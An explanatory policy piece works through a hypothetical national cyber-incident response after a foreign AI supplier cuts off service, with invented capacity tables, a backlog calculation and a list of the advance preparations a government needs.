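
In a hypothetical country of a few million people, the government, hospitals and power companies all rely on one foreign AI model. The country's national agency has 75 responders. Attackers have broken into 30 important networks, and on a Friday evening the supplier's government orders the supplier to cut off foreign users.

The investigations stop first. The agents were tracing intruders through 30 networks, and if their notes are stored only with the supplier, responders have to start again. Alerts pile up at hospitals because the software that sorted them has stopped working. Some hospitals did not know they depended on the model, because it was built into another company's security product (partners of OpenAI alone offer more than 35 such products and services). Automated defenders can keep existing blocks in place but may be unable to judge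 anything new. Programmers lose help with urgent patches. Firewalls, offline backups and older security tools keep working.

The table shows how many of the 30 incidents the agency could then handle at once. As before, an incident takes two responders with the main AI and 7.5 out-of-practice responders with no AI. It takes three responders with a weaker open-weight backup.

| Situation | 75 responders | 25 responders |
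|---|---|---|
| Main AI still working | 30 | 12 |
| No AI | 10 | 3 |
| Backup, with computing power for 15 incidents | 19 | 8 |
| Backup, with computing power for all 30 | 25 | 8 |

An agency with 75 responders and limited computing power can have 45 of them use the backup AI on 15 incidents while the other 30 handle four more without AI. Extra computing power would help this agency but not the one with 25 responders, which runs out of people first. The numbers are invented, but they show why a country has to find its scarcest resource before spending money on the others.

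The outage could also last longer than a weekend. Bahrami and colleagues propose comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery, since damage builds up when attackers cause it faster than victims can repair it. If four new incidents begin each day and each takes five days to resolve, the larger agency closes two a day without AI, so its backlog grows by two a day. After 19 days, the length of the Fable 5 cut-off, the backlog has grown by 38 incidents. With the backup and computing power for 15 incidents, the agency closes 3.8 a day, and its backlog grows by only about four over the same period.

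Even with the backup, 11 networks have nobody working on them on the first evening. An official has to decide which ones wait and whether to disconnect them. A power company may refuse to disconnect its control systems if the agency can only give advice, so the agency needs the legal authority to order it beforehand. The official also needs a priority list that reflects which hospitals can take one another's patients and how long each water system can run by hand.

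Allies could send help, though perhaps not much. If they use the same supplier, the order has cut them off too, and they will need their responders for their own hospitals. An agreement with a country that uses different models is more useful, as long as its staff already have permission to see the victims' data when the attack begins.

The country can't arrange most of this on the day:

| Needed on the first day | What the country must have done |
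|---|---|
| A model that still works | Downloaded a backup, checked it for hidden faults and tested it on local incidents |
| Machines to run it | Bought or reserved enough computing power inside the country |
| A quick switch | Built a platform that works with several models, and kept its own copies of prompts and investigation records |
| People who can direct the work | Trained responders for years and had them practise with the backup and without AI |
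| Power to disconnect a network | Passed the law and named the official on call |
| Knowledge of who is affected | Required critical organisations to find out which of their products use which models |

The platform and the list of dependent products are probably the cheapest to start with, and they would also help during an ordinary technical outage. Training responders takes longest, so if a government waits for a cut-off before hiring them, none may be ready before its main AI is restored.
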